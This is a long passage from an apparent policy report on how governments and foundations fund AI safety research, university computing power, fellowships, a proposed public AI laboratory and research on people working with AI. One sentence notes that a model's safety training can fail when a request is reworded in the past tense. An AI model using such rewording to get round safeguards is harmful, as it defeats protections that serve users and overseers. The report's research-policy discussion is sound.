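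The advisers were kept off the panel so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. The first step, shortlisting the outlines, was much rougher. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline, which would have required reading more than 100 outlines a day. Rejected applicants got no individual feedback, so someone with an unusual idea couldn't tell whether the readers had disliked or misunderstood it.

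Three of the funded projects show how varied the research is:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system with one part that proposes explanations and another that checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is how designers could influence an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and what it forgets.
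- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. Today's methods produce capable models, but researchers can't easily tell in advance which of many possible solutions the training will settle on.

A company would have little reason to fund the economics project. The Stanford project could also make training faster, so companies might want it for commercial reasons, and it might make models more capable as well as safer.

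Bengio also sits on the advisory board that guides the fund's research focus. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications. Because the field is so small, the best-qualified advisers will often be potential grantees too.

Winners own what they invent, but they must let the fund use it and license it to others free of charge. They don't all have to publish, and limits on publication depend on the project and its backer, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Companies may receive an equity investment instead of a grant, and those projects may face extra restrictions on commercially sensitive results. Such restrictions weaken the case for subsidising these projects, because a safety method that stays secret has few spillovers.

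The government promised a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, but staff departures may have contributed. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of the team that ran the fund have left to start Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Researchers who started one-year projects in early 2026 may finish before another round opens.

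### ARIA's single goal and AISI's small grants

The Alignment Project supports many unrelated ideas, while the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds many teams to work on parts of one goal. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme to build tools that let AI write software and prove mathematically that the software is safe. Such a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, whereas a test covers only the cases that somebody tries.

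ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects, at universities including Oxford and Pisa and elsewhere. ARIA wanted them to produce one dissertation-length document defining a shared mathematical language. Other teams turn the theory into software, study how people can supervise it, or apply it to practical problems. Sixty separate projects would struggle to build such a tool, because no one would make the pieces fit together. But if ARIA has chosen the wrong goal, much of its work may be wasted at once.

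ARIA (2025) invited proposals, due by October 1, 2025, for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine-learning part of the programme. It had earlier paid several teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, but it then cancelled the competition. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains that ordinary commercial models were improving so quickly that many of the planned abilities would soon exist anyway. He told a colleague that ARIA would probably not choose any of the teams. The colleague suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

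Cancelling the grant was sensible, since there is little point in spending public money on something that companies are about to provide, but it was hard on the applicants who had already prepared proposals. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, says that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. Ammann also thinks that countries have become less likely to agree soon to require such proofs before companies deploy powerful AI, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. New teams will write secure software in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it. The programme ends in 2027.

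AISI has also made much smaller grants to study what happens when hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on AI. It chose 20 projects for this grant scheme, its first. Each could receive up to £200,000 (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Grants of this size suit early work on problems that are not yet well defined, but are too small to pay for following a hospital system for years. A third programme, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on misuse and security. UK AISI's *Grants* says applicants had to propose work that would not happen without the money. AISI has since closed all three programmes to applications, according to a copy of its grants page on the website Granted.

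### What the United States and others fund

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) no longer offers *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the safety programme it ran with Open Philanthropy. NSF published the call in February 2023, set the last deadline for January 2024 and has since archived it. The programme funded research on AI that remains safe in extreme conditions. It required anyone who claimed that a system was safe to provide rigorous evidence, from mathematical proof or careful analysis backed by tests.

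The closest replacement is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in June 2026. It will fund university-led work on interpretability, control, and the ability of AI systems to withstand deliberate attacks. NSF justifies the program with a version of the market-failure argument, saying that companies neglect many AI problems that matter to national security because solving them brings no immediate commercial benefit.

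A forum of universities, companies and government agencies will choose and manage the AI Forge projects, and a nonprofit will handle the administration. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, puts the grants at $750,000 to $3 million. Universities will submit short summaries of their ideas and then present them at a "Pitch Day", according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* says the forum's members will share the results, preferably as open source. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to a request for universities to describe what they could contribute. NSF planned to start the forum in summer 2026, but DARPA still says it will establish the forum.

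AI Forge covers important technical problems, but a programme designed for national security is unlikely to pay for research on AI tutors or lonely chatbot users. NSF's general grants could fund that research, but they have become scarcer. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's research account was about $7.18 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Within it, the six older research divisions lost 16 percent, while the newer technology division gained 46 percent. The old safety programme belonged to the computing division, one of the six older divisions. The technology division is NSF's partner in AI Forge.

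NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress meant for research over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The 2027 budget remains unsettled, and temporary funding expires on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that total federal research funding would probably fall in 2027. The $5 billion pledge is for using AI in science, not for making AI safe.

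Canada contributes to the Alignment Project through its AI safety institute and CIFAR, a research organisation. Researchers can also get European Union money through general competitions. The University of Southampton's *From AI authoritarianism to melting glaciers* (2026) describes four new projects that will share nearly €7.5 million from the European Research Council. The average grant, almost €1.9 million, is about four times the Alignment Project's average. But AI safety researchers have to compete for these grants with researchers from every other field, including oceanography.

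### How foundations choose

Coefficient Giving has changed its process to make grants faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

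The foundation also encourages groups it already supports to ask for more money, especially for computing power and salaries. Through a new scheme, Project Tailwind, it is looking for people to start ambitious safety organisations, and it thinks many employees of AI companies would be good candidates. It wants to move quickly because AI could transform the world within a few years, and because organisations need time to grow before they can use the large donations that may come from newly rich AI employees. Both reasons are reasonable, but a funder that encourages larger requests can't treat their size as evidence of how much money the field needs.

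Some foundations give individuals a budget to distribute, a practice called "regranting". In 2025, 13 people gave away $2 million through Manifund, a nonprofit that organises such schemes. Manifund argues that no professional grantmaker can know everyone worth funding and that an outsider's few best ideas may be better than a professional's hundredth. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that got $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later joined Resolution. Manifund compares this funding to buying shares in a start-up and estimates that its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million cost of its entire regranting programme.

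That figure depends on Coefficient Giving's later decision to give Resolution $160 million, so it mostly reflects the regrantors' success in spotting a group that a bigger funder would later support. It doesn't measure how much safer Timaeus made anyone. Manifund also picked the example because it turned out well. Still, Timaeus got money when it needed to start, and a grant of that size could easily have been too small for a large foundation to consider.

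Other foundations hold open calls, often with simpler forms than a government uses. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* mostly supports people willing to work at its offices in San Francisco or Berlin. The routes differ greatly in size and speed:

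| Route | Usual amount | Who can receive it | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Universities, nonprofits and companies | Planned for 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline; winners announced after 23 |
| Coefficient Giving | Sometimes tens of millions of dollars | Existing grantees, new groups and founders | 12 days and six weeks in two recent cases |
| Manifund | Budgets of about $100,000 for each regrantor to divide | Anyone a regrantor finds promising | No fixed time |
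| Astralis Foundation | $100,000 to $2 million | Researchers, writers, builders and organisers | Within 8 weeks |
| Foresight Institute | $30,000 to $100,000, plus computing power and office space | Individuals, teams and companies | About three months after the deadline |

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts, because these require less paperwork and let it change the terms. Funding projects one year at a time could make it harder for a university to promise someone a three-year job.

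### One very large grant or many small ones

Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is more than four times the total that the Alignment Project gave to 60 teams. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders argue that size has advantages. Researchers who work together every day can combine partial results that might take small groups months to share. AI companies may give their most powerful models only to groups with strong security, which is expensive. Resolution also wants to spend heavily on AI that helps with the research, and its founders think one large organisation can raise money for this more easily than several small ones.

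Resolution chose not to join an AI company. It says company safety teams are pursuing too few ideas, and that it can warn the public more loudly from outside if it finds the problem is very hard. To avoid pursuing too few ideas itself, it plans to give several research directors wide freedom over their own teams. It acknowledges that hiring experienced researchers may leave fewer of them to start other groups or train newcomers.

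*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Resolution has only one funder for now and hopes to find others once it has shown results. An organisation with several funders has more room to disagree with any one of them. FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from a group of funders that included Coefficient Giving, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

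The OpenAI Foundation plans to make AI safety grants and may soon become another large funder. But almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it would be a poor choice as the only funder of research on OpenAI's models.

### When speed is worth the mistakes

A quick decision saves time but allows less checking. Suppose a fast review picks useful projects 50 percent of the time, and a careful one takes six months longer but picks them 60 percent of the time. If a useful project does good from the day it starts until a date three years from now, the average grant brings

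fast: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 years of benefit; careful: 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 years.

The two methods are then equally good. The fast method is better if the research will matter for only two years, and the careful one is better if it will matter for ten. So Coefficient Giving's hurry makes sense if AI will transform the world in a few years, but someone who expects slower progress should want more checking.

The harm a mistake could do also matters. A regrantor who wastes $20,000 has done little harm, so a committee is unnecessary. Coefficient Giving agreed to the $160 million grant within six weeks of the first conversation, though a grant that large can change which subjects a whole field studies and where its best people work. The conditions on part of the money provide a later check on growth, but not on the quality of the research. A short outside review would have added little delay to a grant meant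 to last for years.

Public funders are more obliged to explain their decisions, but they also take shortcuts. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that a publicly funded British cybersecurity competition used AI to reject half of the applications before any person read them. The applicants could reasonably object that nobody was responsible for the judgement. A funder with too many applications would do better to ask for a one-page outline first and have a person read it.

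### Who sets the agenda

Having several funders helps most when they disagree. Suppose that an unusual but good idea has a 20 percent chance of appealing to any one funder. If five funders judge it independently, its chance of attracting at least one is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67 percent.

If all five think alike, the chance is still only 20 percent. Safety funders are somewhere between these extremes, but they have many connections to one another. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, helped pay for NSF's programme. It now funds Redwood Research, whose chief executive advises the Alignment Project, and Resolution, whose founders used to run it. These people may agree because they know the subject well. But a researcher whose idea they all dislike has few other places to apply, especially while AISI's programmes are closed and NSF's general grants are shrinking.

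Companies have influence too. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI says its contribution did not affect how AISI selected projects and only let AISI fund more proposals that had already passed expert review. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 extra projects. This arrangement is good for the public as long as OpenAI doesn't score proposals in later rounds. OpenAI could still do so, because the fund's rules let each backer apply its own criteria.

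In AI Forge, companies help choose the questions from the start. DARPA (2026) drew the programme's 15 research challenges partly from a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies. The companies know which technical problems are hardest, and universities need their models and computing power. DARPA also tells companies that joining will help them shape how others verify future AI systems. A company might propose excellent research on making its models resist attacks, but it has less reason to propose testing whether its own safety claims are true. The forum plans to revise its challenges every six months, which would give universities and agencies a regular chance to add questions the companies left out.

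## How can universities get the computing power and people to study advanced AI?

Universities can't match AI companies' chips or salaries, but most safety research and much basic research don't require them to. They mainly lack a few dozen good chips for a few weeks at a time, engineers who know how to use them, and permission to look inside company models. Public computing programmes supply some of the chips. A large public laboratory could supply more, but one that tried to build the world's best models would be expensive and possibly dangerous.

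### Where AI researchers go

In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work in industry. By 2020 almost 70 percent did, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting priced out of the field.

Industry's share of new PhDs has since fallen, from a peak of 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Companies hired slightly more new PhDs in 2024 than in 2022 (288, up from 280), but university hiring rose much more, from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the story of a "brain drain". The numbers are small, however, and cover only first jobs after the PhD. Some of the new academics may have temporary posts and leave for companies later, and the figures don't include professors who have already left.

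Companies still pay AI researchers much more than universities do. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) compares the $113,000 average salary of American computer science professors with the $335,000 earned by AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because professors who specialise in AI probably earn more than the average. The gap is far larger at the very top. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) cites reports that Meta offered some researchers $100 million or more. Universities cannot match such offers, but they could keep some people who would accept $200,000 and interesting work.

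Immigration rules may matter as much as salaries. More than half of the people who earned AI-related PhDs in the United States in 2024 were not US residents. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Letting more of these PhD graduates stay would cost the government much less than raising professors' pay.

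Researchers also leave universities for companies to get the chips they need for their experiments. A shared public computer might therefore help universities keep staff as well as run experiments.

### What different kinds of research require

Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. That comparison makes the universities' position look hopeless, but it matters only for research that needs hundreds of thousands of chips. The requirements vary widely:

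| What researchers need | What they can study | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model, through its public interface | How the model answers, and how to get around its safeguards | Fees, and changes to the model |
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download | What happens inside a model, and how retraining changes it | Enough chips to hold the largest models |
| A fully open model, with its training data and code | Where a behaviour came from | Very few such models exist |
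| Small models trained from scratch | Which training choices cause which results | Weeks of computing, and engineers |
| The inside of a company's unreleased model | Whether findings hold for the most capable systems | The company's permission |
| Training at the scale of the leading companies | Effects that appear only in the largest models | Billions of dollars and a large staff |

Someone with only a laptop and a small budget can find weaknesses in AI models, such as safety training that fails when a request is reworded in the past tense. Testing AI agents costs more. Running one model on the Remote Labor Index could cost $36,000, at up to $150 for each of its 240 projects. That is a lot for a PhD student but not for a research grant. Money can't solve the other problem with using models through an interface. The models themselves remain unavailable, which limits the research that people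 can do with them, as the workshop report *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) points out.

Open-weight models remove that limit, but the largest ones need many chips. A model usually stores each of its parameters in two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one good desktop GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The GPUs that well-equipped universities use hold 80 gigabytes each, so a researcher would need

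2,000 / 80 = 25 GPUs

just to load the model. Retraining it takes several times more memory. Researchers can compress a model to a quarter of its size, but this can change the behaviour they want to study.

Training a model from scratch lets researchers change one thing at a time. For example, controlled experiments later showed that the training objective of the image model CLIP contributed less to its strong results in 2021 than many people had thought. Such experiments don't need the world's best model, and companies have little reason to run them once a product works.

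For unreleased models, the obstacle is the company. A university with 10,000 chips would still need permission to study one.

### How many chips are missing

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers about the computing power available to them. The typical researcher had four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample was small and partly recruited through Twitter, so it gives only a rough picture of 2024.

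They then measured how long it would take to train Pythia, a family of language models with published training details, on hardware that academics might have:

| Parameters | Four desktop GPUs (RTX 3090) | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
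| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

These times depend on good engineering. With ordinary settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would take 41 days on four A100s instead of 18. The better settings are worth about as much as five more A100s, which would have cost $95,000. A university that buys chips but can't hire anyone to set them up properly may waste much of its money.

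More chips don't guarantee better research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had at least 84 percent of the reported GPU capability but no more than 32 percent of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. The median paper in 2025 used the equivalent of about four A100 GPUs.

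*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that research with more computing power got more citations. It found no strong link between computing power and whether the researchers worked in universities or companies.

Both studies cover only completed research, so they miss experiments that students abandon for lack of chips. They also leave out research that companies keep secret. The studies are good evidence that researchers can do useful work with a few GPUs, but only weak evidence that more GPUs would not help.

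A rough calculation suggests how much more would be useful. Suppose a country has 900 research teams, and each needs 64 H100s for a quarter of the year. That would be enough to load a trillion-parameter model or to train many small ones. If the teams shared the chips perfectly, they would need

900 × 64 × 0.25 = 14,400 chips.

At the 2024 price of about $30,000 each, these chips would cost about $430 million, before buildings, electricity and staff. They would provide far more computing power than universities have, but less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The number of teams and their needs are guesses, but a rich country could afford even five times this amount.

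### America's shared computers

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models from government agencies and companies. NSF counts more than 25 private partners. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

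In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single website for requesting resources, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. This work is useful, but most of it does not add computing power. Even if the centre spent all of its $7 million a year on H100s, it could buy only about 230 a year.

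More hardware may come from a $100 million programme that NSF announced in August for state and regional computing hubs. Universities are also pooling resources, which helps keep expensive chips from sitting idle. The University of Kentucky's *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* describes a group of 15, and New York State's Empire AI, announced in 2024, gives several of the state's universities a shared computing centre.

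Shared computers don't automatically help the researchers with the fewest resources. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Some of that is reasonable, since those universities do more research. But applying takes time and often technical help, and professors who teach many classes have little of either. Allen and Taufer also note that NSF's award for ACCESS, an older programme that shares out time on national computers, ends in 2027. A gap between the programmes would hurt smaller universities most.

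### Public computing in Britain and Europe

Britain has put more money into its own hardware. The £250 million first stage of its AI Research Resource paid for two supercomputers. OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) lists 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI at Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn at Cambridge. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030.

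First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, the equivalent of between four and five chips running nonstop. If Isambard's chips are about as fast as H100s, that is enough to train the largest model in the table above once. Large research partnerships can get up to 150,000 hours over six months, the equivalent of 34 chips. That would be a big improvement for many academics, and it is close to what most safety research needs.

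Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, describes a government-commissioned evaluation that praises the speed of the resource's set-up as "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities have used its machines for 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to innovations, new products or new services, though getting that access free gave them a strong reason to praise it.

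There was enough computing capacity during the period the evaluation covered, but demand is now nearing the limit, partly because the government also offers computing time to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund. If start-ups and universities compete for the same chips, ministers may favour projects that promise economic growth. Reserving a fixed share for research with no commercial sponsor would prevent this.

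Supercomputers also age quickly, so a government can't rely on one machine for ten years. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Britain's next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, will serve many sciences besides AI. EPCC (2026), the centre that will run it, is still choosing a supplier and expects to open the service in early 2028.

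The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with its members. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that Switzerland planned to give its universities a machine with 10,000 H100s. Per person, that is a much larger commitment than Britain's first stage.

None of this closes the gap with companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicted that programmes of this kind would widen access considerably but were unlikely to do much about the divide in AI research and development. A programme can give hundreds of teams what they need without enabling any of them to build a leading model.

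### Open models and smaller machines

A government can also reduce the computing that researchers need. A fully open model, released with its training data, saves each university from training its own and lets researchers trace a behaviour back to that data. The best-known examples are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter version takes up 64 gigabytes, so it just fits on a single A100 chip. However, safety researchers can't use it to study the behaviour of much larger models, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in those.

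Britain is also paying for research on AI that needs fewer chips. WebWire's *UKRI launches two AI research labs to stay ahead in global race* describes a £60 million investment in two laboratories, led by University College London and Oxford. One will build open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways for AI to learn without huge central computers. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) presents the investment as a recognition that Britain cannot outspend the big technology companies. It is a good use of public money because companies with huge stocks of chips rarely fund such risky research.

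### Fellowships

Fellowships help universities pay for people. In November 2026 UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows, funded with more than £39 million of government money. That is about £2 million each, which should be enough for a salary, a small team and some equipment.

But 17 of the 20 fellowships help experts in other subjects use AI, and only three are for bringing leading AI researchers to Britain. Among the 17, one fellow will study more than a million handwritten wills, and another will improve measurements of neutrinos for monitoring nuclear reactors. A few of the 17 projects may still teach us about AI itself. One physicist, for example, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy systems for detecting very rare events. The scheme may be excellent for science, but it does little to replace the AI researchers whom universities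 lose to companies.

A fellowship aimed at that problem would also pay for engineers, whom universities often pay as support staff. Stanford HAI's directors argue that universities lack the right balance of researchers and software engineers to teach students to build large models. Twenty engineers at $335,000 each would cost $6.7 million a year, about as much as the NAIRR centre. They would be a bargain if they doubled the useful output of a national computer.

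### A CERN for AI

Some researchers and politicians want a much larger public laboratory, which they often compare to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. About two dozen countries pay for CERN's accelerators, which no university could afford, and thousands of physicists use them while keeping their jobs at home. An AI version would have a very large computer, a permanent staff of engineers and visiting researchers from many countries.

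The case for a public laboratory is strongest for research that needs very large-scale training. Such a laboratory could train the same large model several times on different data to see which data make it deceptive or unreliable. A company would rarely pay for the extra runs and might not publish the results. The laboratory could also study its own models without asking anyone's permission. Since people everywhere benefit from better safety methods, it would be fair for many countries to share the cost.

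The bill would be large. In 2024 the AI company xAI was training its models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each. The laboratory would also have to keep buying. Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months. If that continued for the two years it might take to agree on a site and build a computer, the leading models would by then use

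2<sup>24/5</sup> ≈ 28 times

as much computing as when the governments started. Britain's quick work on Isambard-AI suggests that one determined government can move fast, but twenty governments would probably argue about where to put the building.

Salaries would cost less than chips but might be a harder political problem. Paying 500 researchers $335,000 each would cost about $170 million a year, compared with $3 billion for chips, but many governments would struggle to justify paying a researcher more than a minister. The laboratory could offer freedom to publish and a clear public purpose, which would attract some people, though probably not those who want to be paid $100 million.

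A more serious objection is that the laboratory might become another competitor in the race to build more powerful AI. In Gan's model, each of three evenly matched companies accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percent. If a fourth equal competitor joined and nothing else in the model changed, the figure would be

4 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 3 × 0.5 = 1% + 11.25% ≈ 12.3%.

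Every competitor would then be less willing to slow down. A public laboratory has no profits to protect, so it might choose not to race. But governments that had spent billions on it would want results, and some would support it mainly to catch up with the United States or China.

The laboratory would also have to decide how much to publish. Publishing everything could help others build dangerous models, but keeping its best methods secret would make it much less of a public good. CERN has had little need to worry about this because discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be misused.

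These problems mostly come from trying to train the world's most powerful models, which is also the goal that excites many of the idea's supporters. A laboratory could instead run the largest open-weight models for visiting researchers, train medium-sized ones for controlled experiments, and provide secure rooms where outsiders could examine company models under agreed terms. The 14,400 chips in the earlier example would be a reasonable number to start with.

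Stanford HAI's directors propose a middle option, in which university centres on several continents would share computers, data, models and professional staff. This would avoid a fight over where to put a single laboratory and leave room for different ideas. It would be badly suited to training one enormous model, because the chips in a training run usually have to exchange data very quickly. That may be an advantage for a laboratory meant to study AI without joining the race to develop it.

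## How could public money support AI that complements workers?

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that governments fund research on how people and AI work best together, buy tools that help nurses and teachers, offer prizes, and stop taxing workers more heavily than software. Buying tools is the most powerful of these, because American governments already pay for much of the country's health care and most of its schooling. The research may be the easiest to justify, since a person working with AI does worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Little of today's funding goes to buying such tools or to this research.

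### Four proposals

The table links each proposal to a failure that it could correct, which Gans thought the economists had not done.

| Proposal | Failure it could correct | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for research on how people and AI work together | Competitors can copy a good design, so its inventor captures only part of the value | Research agencies and their expert reviewers |
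| Purchasing in health care and education | Developers expect customers to want automation, so other tools arrive late or never | Public health insurers, states and school districts |
| Competitive prizes | Officials who choose a supplier in advance may choose badly | An agency sets the goal and judges pick the winner |
| Equal taxes on labour and software | Taxes make automation look cheaper than it really is | Congress |

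The last two mainly fix government mistakes, so even someone who doubts that the market is biased could support them. Acemoglu and colleagues also want a group of AI experts inside the federal government to advise other agencies, because officials who can't judge AI tools will make poor choices when buying them. Their remaining proposals, such as stricter antitrust enforcement and looser licensing rules, depend more on law than on money.

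### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 percent of people working alone. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

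One of the experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and people advised by the AI 69 percent. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, they are both right about 40 percent of the time and disagree about 48 percent of the time. Someone who sides with the right answer in a fraction *q* of the disagreements will then be right

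0.40 + 0.48*q*

of the time. Always following the AI would make *q* about 0.69. The actual result implies that people managed only about 0.60, so their judgement made things worse. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

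Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT-style tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. As in the earlier experiments, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself.

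People can trust AI too much or too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong advice. In another, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. A company that sells such tools has little reason to publish results like these, so there is a good case for public funding of this research.

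Better design may help. In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the earlier review found just three experiments that had divided the work in advance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Talking with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and talking with a much weaker model by about 16. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone.

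Riedl and Weidmann also examined an older experiment in which people received advice from an AI but could not talk to it. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may explain the difference between the two experiments, but they also used different questions and AI systems. A trial that randomly gave people either advice or a conversation, with the same model and questions, would be cheap and much more convincing than this comparison.

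This research could also produce results that workers won't like. In the 2024 review, a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models improve, more tasks will probably fall into the second group. Researchers can look for the parts of a job where a person still adds something, but there may not be any.

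### Buying for hospitals and schools

In 2023, government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion, or 43 percent, of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care. Most of that $2.1 trillion came from Medicare, which covers older people, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. The public share is less than half, but it is enough to influence almost every hospital. Public money also makes up 92 percent of spending on schools and 39 percent on higher education. Acemoglu and colleagues call the public the majority stakeholder in both health care and education, which overstates its share of health care spending.

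Just 0.1 percent of public spending on health care is $2.1 billion, three-quarters of what the president requested for all federal AI research in fiscal 2026. If public buyers spent that much on AI tools for nurses, developers who neglect such tools because they see no customers would soon notice the demand.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the government set goals for AI that supports health workers and teachers, then buy products that meet those goals. Medicare and Medicaid could also set payment rates for AI-assisted care by nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. They don't want the government to build the tools or dictate exactly how people use them.

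Payment rules can decide whether a clinic keeps staff involved in care. Suppose a consultation costs a clinic $60 with a nurse and an AI tool, or $10 with AI alone. If the insurer pays $75 for either, the clinic makes $15 with the nurse and $65 without, so it drops the nurse. If the insurer pays $75 for a consultation with the nurse but $20 for one with AI alone, the clinic makes $15 with the nurse and $10 without, so it keeps the nurse. The nurse adds $50 to the cost of each consultation, so the rule is good value only if patients or others gain at least that much. Otherwise, it protects the nurse's job at the expense of other care.

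Letting nurse practitioners use AI to take on doctors' work is also expertise-levelling, which might greatly benefit nurses and patients but lower doctors' pay. The American Medical Association has long resisted this shift, and payment rules would achieve little in states whose licensing laws forbid it.

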